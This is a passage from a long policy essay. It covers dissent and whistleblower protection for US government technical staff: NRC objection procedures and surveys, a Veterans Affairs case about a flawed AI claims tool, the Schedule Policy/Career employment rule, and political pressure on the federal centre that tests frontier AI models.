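For the 2000 audit, the inspector general's staff interviewed 59 people, 27 of whom had filed objections. Sixteen of the 27 said some form of retaliation followed a filing. Across all the interviews, 18 people described 30 instances of what the auditors called perceived retaliation or chilling effect. Thirteen of the 30 involved harm to someone's job or career, such as a lower appraisal, a transfer out of a specialty or an investigation of the objector. Most of the others were complaints about the process, such as late decisions and panels that ignored part of the objection. One long-serving employee who had objected was not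 afraid for himself but had advised a newer colleague not to file.

William Travers, then the executive director, replied that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus" and that the agency should not judge it by whether objectors were satisfied. That is reasonable, since an engineer who is wrong should be overruled and may resent it, but it does not answer the complaints about transfers and appraisals.

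The agency revised its procedure for differing professional opinions in 2004 and introduced non-concurrence in 2006. In 2010 the inspector general investigated claims that managers had lowered employees' performance ratings for non-concurring. Several had received lower scores in the next rating period, but the auditors could not establish that the objections were the reason. A comparison with similar colleagues who had not objected would have been more informative, because some employees' scores fall in any given year. The inspector general's *Audit of NRC’s Non-Concurrence Process* nevertheless called the process "a valuable tool".

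### The 75 per cent figure

The NRC's enforcement office surveyed participants about the agency's dissent procedures in 2013 and reported the results in 2014. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* reported that 75 per cent of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, 25 per cent thought managers had passed them over for promotion, and 25 per cent reported verbal abuse. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views.

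The survey went only to employees whose non-concurrences had closed between 2007 and 2013. In the reprisal study, the NRC described the result more cautiously than the news report did. It said respondents "believed that their performance evaluations were adversely affected", which could mean a slightly lower but still good rating. The agency blacked out the percentages and the number of respondents, saying that readers might otherwise identify individuals.

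The published figures of 75, 63 and 25 per cent could have come from eight people (six, five and two of them respectively) or from some larger groups, but not from a smaller one. The 32 per cent figure can't come from a group of eight, so different numbers of people may have answered different questions. If so, the 75 per cent figure may describe only a handful of objectors.

Government Executive also reported that the inspector general had substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews. According to the NRC, he had confirmed the lower scores but not that the objections caused them. The three-quarters figure therefore shows that most of a probably small group of objectors believed their ratings had suffered, not that managers had punished them. That belief should still worry an agency that wants engineers to speak up.

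The NRC separately surveyed people who had filed differing professional opinions. It said it had contacted the 12 who still worked there and was pleased with their feedback. The survey therefore excluded anyone who had left because of a bad experience. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, later obtained an unredacted page of the results. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he inferred from percentages such as 11 and 22 that nine people had answered.

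Senator Edward Markey cited the non-concurrence survey at a hearing and said that growing numbers of NRC whistleblowers had told his staff about retaliation. An agency spokesman pointed to a division chief who had filed an objection that year and kept his job. That example proves little, because a division chief has much less to fear than a junior inspector. Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014) describes its writer's surprise at the criticism, having always considered the process one of the agency's strengths. The NRC said in a statement in Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire's *Improving NRC’s Internal Processes* (2014) that it had used the survey results to revise the procedure.

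### Surveys of the whole staff

Surveys of all employees have far larger samples, but most respondents have never filed an objection. In late 2015 a consultancy invited about 3,670 NRC employees to take a survey, and 2,561 (70 per cent) responded. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) listed the dissent procedures among the agency's three weakest areas, with scores lower than in both 2009 and 2012.

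The reprisal study gives some of the trends:

| Statement | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Employees can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The first two results improved a great deal by 2009 but did not change significantly afterwards. In the same 2015 survey, 68 per cent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, according to Lochbaum. Some of the other 32 per cent may have been undecided rather than afraid. When a government-wide survey put a similar question to NRC staff in 2017, 69 per cent answered favourably, 17 per cent unfavourably and 14 per cent did not know.

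In the 2015 survey, about 62 per cent of employees said they would be willing to use the dissent procedures and about 15 per cent said they would not. Of those who would not, 82 per cent, or about 12 per cent of all respondents, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The 12 per cent figure is probably the best single estimate of the share of staff who avoided the procedures out of fear, although it omits those who were unsure whether they would file.

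The enforcement office finished its study of reprisal around the end of 2017. Its staff combined the surveys with a focus group from several offices, and repeated the survey of objectors for cases closed between 2014 and 2016. In the new results for differing professional opinions, all respondents reported negative consequences. Lochbaum noted that every answer in these results was either 0 or 100 per cent. There may therefore have been only one respondent.

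The study counted what appeared to be only five formal reports of reprisal in three years, though other reprisals may have gone unreported. Of the departing employees who completed an exit survey between 2014 and early 2017, 7 per cent said fear of reprisal had influenced their decision to leave. The agency had planned to set up a process for handling claims of retaliation by June 2015, but the study still listed an anti-reprisal procedure as something managers could consider. Several members of the focus group thought such a procedure unnecessary or inappropriate.

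The study concluded that the data did "not conclusively identify that reprisal is pervasive" or that the agency had a "chilled work environment". Lochbaum disagreed, because the study defined such an environment as one in which several people perceive that the agency discourages or punishes dissent. He is right under that definition, but most large organisations would also meet it, because so few people have to share the perception. His stronger argument is that the NRC has intervened at nuclear power plants where a smaller share of the workforce was afraid to raise safety concerns than at the agency itself.

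### Whether staff use the channel and change decisions

Staff rarely use either procedure, filing about ten objections a year or fewer while the agency makes thousands of decisions. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) warned against treating that number as a measure of success, since filings might fall because managers had begun to settle disputes earlier or because staff had given up.

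Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures from interviews, written comments and earlier assessments. Data from the agency's tracking systems confirmed the concerns about delay but could not confirm or refute the others. After comparing the NRC with other organisations, he recommended an ombudsman and more openness about outcomes. His interviewees largely agreed that the agency should keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because the agency valued giving staff a formal way to be heard.

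That is a reasonable principle for an employer, but the public has more interest in whether a correct objection can stop a bad decision. The assessments contain much less evidence on this. In the 2000 audit, 9 of the 27 objectors thought the agency had directly addressed their issues. In one case, the panel members reported to a director who opposed the objection, and they rejected it. A later panel whose members did not report to that director reversed the decision. In another case, a panel rejected the technical objection but recommended improvements to the programme. The office director accepted the recommendations, but a division director then ignored them.

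Official records may also omit some of the procedures' successes. If managers change a draft and the objector then agrees to it, the final document does not show the non-concurrence, although the agency keeps the form. Managers may also correct a draft after an informal conversation because they know the engineer could file. Harrison acknowledged that nobody can count those cases.

### The revision of March 2026

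The NRC announced new deadlines for both procedures in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that a non-concurrence had typically taken 59 business days and would now take 11 to 15, depending on its importance. The agency had aimed to complete differing professional opinions in 135 business days, which was longer than the goal in the 2015 directive, and sometimes missed that target. It now aims to complete them in 11 to 21 business days.

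To save time, the agency plans to use a screening tool to rank objections by their significance for safety and give the most serious ones the most resources. Staff will also check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Employees assigned to a case will work only on that case until it is finished, whereas previously they had to fit it around their normal duties.

Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many objections were "not all that safety significant" and that nobody wanted to spend years on an unimportant issue. He said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Congress had asked for something similar in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to keep an objection's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety. Harrison's interviewees had also wanted the effort spent on an issue to match its importance.

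The case for resolving objections faster is strong. In 2000 the inspector general found that formal opinions took about 200 days to resolve on average, or more than 900 if he included two cases that had lasted years. An objection that takes years to resolve can leave a mistake in place and keep the objector in conflict with managers. Full-time reviewers could finish much sooner and think just as carefully.

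The new limit for differing professional opinions looks very tight. The 2015 directive allowed up to 63 calendar days for forming the panel, meeting the objector, writing the report and making the decision, not counting the investigation. The entire process must now take no more than about 30 calendar days. The agency had tested the new system on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Neither was a differing professional opinion, and the average doesn't measure whether the agency answered correctly.

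Another difficulty with the screening tool is that objectors and managers often disagree about how serious a problem is. At Diablo Canyon, managers who accepted the 0.75 g analysis would have seen little danger, while Peck thought the plant should not be running. If the people who rank objections start from the agency's view, they may give the least time to the objections that challenge it most. An objector should be able to contest the ranking before the review begins.

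The benefit to the licensing schedule is also uncertain. Ten objections a year can't cause much of the delay across thousands of decisions, although one non-concurrence could hold up an important licence.

### Pressure from the White House

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which put the NRC under much greater pressure to work quickly. It required the agency to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In the order, Trump blamed the commission for excessive caution and noted that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The NRC cited both the order and the ADVANCE Act as reasons for the 2026 revision.

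Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The law governing the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when "leaders are rowing in the same direction". Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, leaving two of the five seats empty for a time.

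Hanson's dismissal could weaken the dissent procedures, even though he was a political appointee and not a member of the technical staff. Any non-concurrence is sent to the commissioners with the document it concerns, so a commissioner who finds the objection persuasive can vote against the staff's recommendation, much as Robert McDowell resisted his own chairman's cable report at the Federal Communications Commission. An elected president has a fair claim to set energy policy, but a nuclear commissioner who expects to be dismissed for slowing down a reactor has a reason not to cast such a vote. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, the two remaining Democratic commissioners said they thought Trump could dismiss them too.

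Staff may also find it harder to get independent technical support. Under both dissent directives, reviewers can consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The rule may well make better use of the experts' time, but they might be less likely to see a problem with a familiar design, like the one Peck raised.

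It is too early to tell whether staff have become less willing to object. The government cancelled its 2025 survey of federal employees, which would have given an early indication. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had assessed the combined effect on safety of changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They gave the agency 15 days to supply a list of records that included staff non-concurrences.

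## Whether US law protects technical warnings: the Veterans Affairs AI case and the 2026 employment rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures let engineers object, but engineers punished for objecting still have to rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act. A case from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tests whether the Act covers a warning about an AI system. VA managers raised the question of whether evidence that a system doesn't work is a protected disclosure or just one side of a technical argument. The VA pays veterans' benefits and is not a regulator, but technical staff at any agency could face the same question.

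### An AI tool that sorted benefit claims

Veterans applying for disability benefits describe their conditions in ordinary words, such as "ringing in the ear", which the VA has to translate into its own categories, such as tinnitus. The VA built an AI tool, the Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface (CAAPI), to do this automatically. It expected the tool to shorten the wait for a decision by three to five days and save $1.5 million in labour.

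The VA had a real problem to solve. According to the Presidential Innovation Fellows' *VA using machine learning to deliver veterans benefits faster*, which appears to describe the same tool, 98.2 per cent of attempts to submit claims online failed. Goldfine, a VA technology official, told Federal News Network that a backlog at the translation step had been adding five days to each decision, and that the number of successfully automated claims tripled almost overnight once the tool was running.

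In October 2020 the VA took on a fellow from a government technology programme to help shorten the wait. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the fellow tested CAAPI, found that it "was giving wrong predictions", and told his supervisor in March 2021 that its claimed benefits were not real. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool delayed them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks. In April he described the problems in a blog post, which the VA approved.

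The VA repackaged the tool and put it back into use "without any modification to the classifier that underpins the API". In May the fellow took his concerns to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool, saying its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed him on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

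*Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap*, a June 2021 General Services Administration post by a fellow working at the VA, describes a similar delay. It may not be the post in the court case, which dates from April, but it shows how a tool could speed up one step and still lengthen the whole process.

| Average per claim | AI intake | Manual intake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to enter the claim in the system | 3.59 days | 3.77 days |
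| Conditions claimed | 9 | 11 |
| Locations that handled the claim | 3 | 2 |
| Time from receipt to decision | 88.2 days | 83 days |

The tool saved a few hours at the start, but the claims it handled took 5.2 days longer overall, on average. Processing times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 72.4 days, but across hundreds of thousands of claims, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap of even one day between the averages.

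Nobody had assigned claims to the tool at random, so something other than chance or the tool could explain the delay. Claims that arrived through the tool listed fewer conditions, which should have made them quicker to process, but more locations handled them. The post attributed the delay to "possible operational inefficiencies" later in the process, so the tool's translations may not have been the whole cause.

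The post also gives a reason to doubt the VA's original forecast. Its statistical model of manual claims implied that entering every claim instantly would save only 2.6 days. Goldfine's figure of five days could have been right for an earlier backlog, but by 2020 little of that delay remained.

### Why the fellow may pursue his claim

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) dismissed the fellow's appeal for lack of jurisdiction, before any hearing on why the VA had removed him. On 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal. The court considered only whether the fellow's allegations, if true, would support a claim, which was also the question at the same stage of Segarra's lawsuit.

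The fellow alleged gross mismanagement, which the Act lists as a kind of wrongdoing. When a disclosure criticises how an agency runs a programme, courts ask whether the alleged error is so serious that it is "not debatable among reasonable people". Many technical warnings would fail this test, because experts can usually dispute some part of them.

The court held that the fellow's allegations could meet the test and, as Santiago reports, called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". The VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year, so using an unmodified tool on live claims could plausibly be a serious error. The lack of modification seems important because, although reasonable people could disagree about whether to try an imperfect tool, it is much harder to defend bringing back the same classifier after a large analysis had found that it made the wait longer.

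A concurring opinion cautioned that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog. It added that the department "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. The caution is sensible because an agency that tries new software will sometimes get poor results, which are not in themselves mismanagement. An agency can protect itself by answering the analyst and either fixing the tool or explaining why the analysis is wrong.

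The fellow still has to prove his case. The VA's decision to withdraw the tool supports his finding, but it does not show why the VA removed him. The timing and his good rating suggest a connection between his concerns and his removal, and he had told the chief technology officer about those concerns two months earlier. But the VA can try to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have ended his contract anyway, for example because it no longer needed his work.

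The ruling came more than five years after his removal and only gave him the chance to argue his case. By then the VA had stopped using the tool. It has since adopted other AI systems, and The War Horse reported that the average wait for a decision had fallen from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three, with AI as one of several causes. The fellow's evidence concerned one badly performing tool and did not rule out that other AI systems could help.

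He also had a stronger case than many people who test AI would have. He was reporting on his own agency's conduct, so he avoided the unsettled question of whether the Act covers private wrongdoing, and he could measure delays in claims the agency had already processed. Someone who tests a company's model before release usually has to use laboratory results to argue that it could cause harm in the future. That tester would probably need to show a substantial and specific danger to the public, and the ruling on gross mismanagement is of limited help there.

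### The new employment category

The fellow could use this route because the Act covered his post. In 2026 the government moved thousands of senior posts out of that system and into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, in which it can dismiss employees at will.

The category revives Schedule F, which President Trump created in October 2020 and President Biden cancelled before it took effect. Trump brought the idea back in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March, according to the American Institute of Physics. The rule allowed the government to reclassify posts but did not reclassify any itself, which Trump did by executive order on 3 June. The order's appendix lists the posts by agency, according to *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted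 Service*, a memo from OPM's director to agency heads (Kupor, 2026).

In older statutes, Congress excluded posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character from the usual appeals against dismissal and from the Whistleblower Protection Act. Administrations had generally applied those words to political appointees, but the new category applies them to career employees.

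These employees can no longer challenge a dismissal at the MSPB, and their own agency, rather than the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), now investigates their retaliation complaints, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. Retaliation is still against the rules, but the agency accused of it decides whether it happened. If Ortiz, the invented rail engineer, held one of these posts and was transferred after sending the same email, Ortiz could complain only to the rail regulator.

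The VA's experience shows the problem with in-house investigations. Since 2017 it has had an office for accountability and whistleblower protection, which its employees can use as well as the OSC. In 2019 the VA's inspector general found that the office had failed to protect whistleblowers properly in its first two years. GAO later recommended that the office check whether the VA was carrying out its settlements with employees who had complained of retaliation. GAO also noted that the VA had made reforms. But VA staff who distrusted the office could go to the OSC, the main alternative, which employees in the new category can no longer use.

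### Who is in the new category

OPM had estimated that the category could cover about 50,000 posts, but the June order was much narrower. News reports put its size at either 4,800 or 8,000, partly because some counted positions and others people. FEDmanager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions* gives 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, since several people can hold the same kind of post. About 97 per cent of the positions were at grade GS-15, the top of the main federal pay scale, or above. Most of the rest were in the White House budget office. Defense One (2026) cautioned that outsiders could not easily verify the government's totals, because the 200-page appendix identifies posts by internal codes.

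The Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* lists lawyers, budget officers and personnel specialists among the employees the order covers, along with career staff at independent boards and commissions. The Miami Herald reported that the order also covers chief information officers and many senior staff who oversee AI. The official who recommended ending the fellow's VA contract held a similar job.

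The order's focus on senior posts is mostly reassuring for technical staff. It does not reclassify scientists or examiners as a profession, and most people who inspect a plant or review an application rank below GS-15. But some senior scientists hold that grade without managing anyone, and several financial regulators and laboratories use their own pay scales, so neither job title nor grade is enough to tell whether the order covers someone. It isn't clear that any bank examiner or AI tester is on the list, including at the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI models. Examiners at the regional Federal Reserve banks, like Carmen Segarra, are not federal civil servants, so the order does not cover them.

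The larger effect on technical staff may be indirect. Their findings pass through directors and deputy directors before reaching the agency's head, and many of them can now be fired with no right to appeal. A director who fears dismissal has a reason to soften an unwelcome finding before sending it up, even if the examiner who wrote it is fully protected.

The category could also grow. A senior official told MeriTalk in June that there were no plans to add posts at that time. But OPM's estimate of 50,000 suggests the government thought the definition could cover about six times as many people, so employees just below the current cut-off can't be sure they will stay outside it.

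### The argument over accountability

The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* argues that the President relies on officials in policy roles to carry out the programme that voters chose, and that being able to remove them for misconduct or poor performance is "essential to protecting democratic self-government". Trump's 2025 order says these employees need not support the President personally or politically, but must carry out the administration's policies to the best of their ability.

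This argument has some merit. Unelected career officials can delay a policy for years, and the ordinary process for firing a federal employee is so slow that managers often avoid it. Few people would want a new president stuck with a senior official who refuses to carry out lawful instructions.

The Partnership for Public Service replies that the order covers many employees who don't make policy. A government lawyer who tells an agency that its plan is illegal, or a budget officer who says the agency can't spend money that way, is applying limits that Congress set. Making these employees easier to dismiss weakens those limits as well as resistance to a president's programme.

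A president can fairly decide that a regulator should accept more risk in return for faster approvals, and can replace the officials who make those decisions. But an election has no bearing on whether a drug raised the rate of heart attacks or a tool slowed down a claim. Managers could already overrule a finding before 2026, so they did not need at-will dismissal to set policy. The new employment category mainly makes it easier to remove the person who objects. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) noted that the order would let the President dismiss staff who fail to "implement and advocate for his policies". An official whose job includes advocating a policy may find it hard to report that it isn't working.

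### The lawsuits and the power to dismiss staff directly

Unions and advocacy groups began suing over Schedule Policy/Career in early 2025. They argue that Congress meant its exclusion to cover political appointees, and that a president can't take away job protections career employees have already earned. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service outlined the ongoing and potential challenges and ways Congress could change the law. Despite the lawsuits, agencies began moving employees into the category in June. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) described the order as making over 8,000 employees removable at will, far fewer than the 50,000 whose protections the January 2025 order had threatened. The smaller number may make the category easier to defend in court, since a judge is more likely to accept that a senior director influences policy than that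 a junior analyst does.

The government has also claimed a more direct power to dismiss staff. In March 2025 it fired Elizabeth Oyer, the Justice Department's pardon attorney, in a memo that cited Article II of the Constitution, which gives the President executive power. Oyer says she was fired after declining to recommend that the actor Mel Gibson regain the right to own a gun. If Article II lets the government dismiss someone in her position regardless of the civil service laws, the government doesn't need to put that person in a special category first.

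Oyer is contesting her removal. Her lawyers' motion of February 2026, published by Democracy Forward (2026), cites two of the Supreme Court's main decisions on removal. In *Myers* (1926) the Court recognised a broad presidential power to remove executive officers, and in *Morrison* (1988) it upheld a law that protected a prosecutor from dismissal without good cause. Much of the argument concerns "officers", a constitutional term for people who exercise significant government authority. Most examiners and scientific reviewers are ordinary employees, so a ruling for the government on officers would not automatically apply to them, though it could apply to some of the managers who decide what happens to their findings.

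Fired federal staff have had some success in court. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that a divided court upheld an order requiring intelligence agencies to let officers appeal after they lost their jobs over work on diversity and accessibility. The ruling did not reinstate them, but it is notable because intelligence staff have fewer legal protections than most civil servants.

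### The Special Counsel and the Board

Technical staff outside the new category can still go to the OSC and the MSPB, but both have lost much of their independence from the President. Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, on 7 February 2025, although the law allowed his removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds as for a nuclear commissioner. A judge reinstated Dellinger, and he challenged the mass dismissal of recently hired federal workers. In March an appeals court let his removal take effect, and he gave up his case. In April the OSC dropped the workers' complaints.

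Two members of Trump's cabinet then served in turn as acting head of the OSC while keeping their main jobs. The first was Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, whose department employs many of the people who bring complaints to the OSC. The OSC's career investigators continued to work on cases, and an acting head can stand aside from a particular one, but a whistleblower at the VA still had good reason to wonder how independent the office was.

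The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) faced similar disruption in 2025. Trump dismissed one of its members, Cathy Harris, in February, and the Supreme Court allowed her removal to stand while she challenged it. An appeals court ruled for the President in December. The Board had only one member for about six months, and it needs two to decide appeals from its own judges' decisions. According to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a new member, James Woodruff, joined in October 2025. The report also describes a surge in cases, many from employees fired in mass dismissals, that put heavy demands on the Board's resources. Whistleblowers with complicated technical claims have to wait in the same queue as these employees.

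These changes have given employees a new argument for going straight to court. Judge Walton had dismissed most of the FDA device reviewers' lawsuit because Congress wanted such complaints to go through the OSC and the MSPB first. In June 2025, in a case involving immigration judges, an appeals court told a lower court to consider whether that reasoning still holds if the two bodies no longer work as Congress intended. Oyer's lawyers also cite that case. The argument is reasonable, but a lawsuit costs far more than an OSC complaint, and few examiners could afford one.

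### How agencies treated the 2025 dissent letters

In the summer of 2025, staff at several agencies signed open letters against the administration's cuts and policies, and the agencies responded very differently.

| Agency | Signatories | Response |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | More than 300, about 90 of them named | The director defended respectful dissent and met some signatories. The agency put a leading organiser on leave in November |
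| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | About 270, more than 170 of them named | It put about 140 on leave within days, then dismissed several and suspended others without pay |
| National Science Foundation | 149, all but one anonymous | No known dismissals for signing |
| NASA | Nearly 300, many of them anonymous | No known dismissals for signing |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | More than 180, about 35 of them named | It put most of the named employees on leave the next day |

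The EPA, the only regulator among the five agencies, went furthest. FEMA also acted quickly against people who had signed by name, but the EPA punished signatories on a much larger scale. The lack of known dismissals at the National Science Foundation proves little, since managers there could identify only one signatory. The NIH is a better comparison because dozens of its staff gave their names and kept their jobs. It put the organiser on leave five months after the letter, and that delay makes the motive harder to establish.

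The EPA said that it had "zero tolerance" for employees who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda and that the letter misled the public about the agency's work. It also objected that people had signed with their official titles. An agency can reasonably stop staff from appearing to speak on its behalf, but the EPA could have told them to remove the titles. Suspending or dismissing people is a severe response to a letter openly presented as dissent.

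The law protects these signatories differently from the VA fellow. He reported a measured failure in one tool, whereas the EPA letter mostly criticised the agency's direction, such as its treatment of science and its plans to close its research office. Much of that is policy disagreement, which the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover. The signatories have a stronger First Amendment argument, because they were speaking as citizens on a matter of public concern rather than as part of their jobs. Courts then weigh their right to speak against the agency's need to run efficiently.

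An examiner who puts a warning in an official report generally can't rely on the First Amendment, as the judge in Segarra's case pointed out, but may have a claim under the Act if the warning is specific enough. A public letter has a better chance of constitutional protection, but it also shows managers who signed it. In December 2025, six of the dismissed EPA employees argued that the agency had violated their right to free speech. They had to take the argument to the MSPB first, which had regained its quorum only two months earlier.

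## Staff at the public bodies that test or regulate frontier AI

The US government employees who test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can use the same retaliation law as the fellow at Veterans Affairs. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set up the unit in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the government gave it its current name in the second half of 2026.

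CAISSI, a center within NIST, tests AI models but does not regulate them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. It also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. The center is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so staff who find a flaw in an American model work for a unit that also promotes American models.

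By May 2026 the centre had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. But nobody in the companies or the federal government is legally required to act on the results, as the AI policy outlet Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

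### CAISSI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, headed the centre for four days in April 2026. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove him, and that observers attributed this partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

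On either account, Burns had not been there long enough to produce a finding that could have prompted retaliation. An administration can choose who leads such an office, and a recent Anthropic employee would have had an obvious conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models. But other people at the centre also came from AI companies, and they could see that their former employers might count against them.

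On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. It also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials.

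Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help outside researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The centre continued to publish some evaluations. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Six days later, it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model conducted jointly with the British government's testers. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during AI training, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's abilities, which is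 open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

All three of those assessments concerned Chinese models. The most recent evaluations of particular American models on the list appear to be joint tests with the UK in late 2024, so the June instruction can't be the only reason the public sees so few. The centre may also have stopped reporting whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although the administration's own AI plan had told it to study this and publish the results where appropriate. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained that it had.

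Khanna made the complaint in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He also asked why the department had removed material about its testing agreements from its website, why the centre could not publish its reports, and why its leaders kept leaving. Fall had left in July after three months in the post. The letter first calls his departure a resignation and later, citing press reports, says the White House ousted him. Commerce called it a resignation, and an official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement to Mitchell did not mention this and called Fall the centre's "next Director". Neither explanation involves a dispute over a test result.

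Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

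In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. Reuters also reported that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the AP story.

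### Pressure on the centre and on its employees

None of these accounts shows that anyone punished a CAISSI employee for a technical finding. They describe a head who left before starting work in earnest, another who resigned, a restriction on publication and a new reporting line. All of these put pressure on the institution, and the restriction on publication could sideline its staff as a group. The critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, but they give no example of a finding that officials changed.

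The two former officials' request for anonymity is slight evidence of a chilling effect. They thought that speaking openly could hurt people who still work there. Witnesses in the inquiry into Kevin Martin's FCC were similarly afraid to testify. The former officials may be wrong about the danger, and two cases are too few to show how common the fear is.

Staff had been at risk once before, for reasons unrelated to their findings, when the administration planned in February 2025 to dismiss recently hired employees across NIST. Fortune (2025) warned that this could be fatal to the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation. Testers who stayed would also have learned how insecure their jobs were.

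The three officials' planned move to the White House could be a promotion or a way to sideline them. Their names were not public in October, and it's unclear what work they would leave behind. If they keep their access to test results and gain a say in decisions, they will have lost nothing. To tell which it is, an outsider would need to know who replaced them and whether the replacements reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

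### The arguments for secrecy and for a closer White House role

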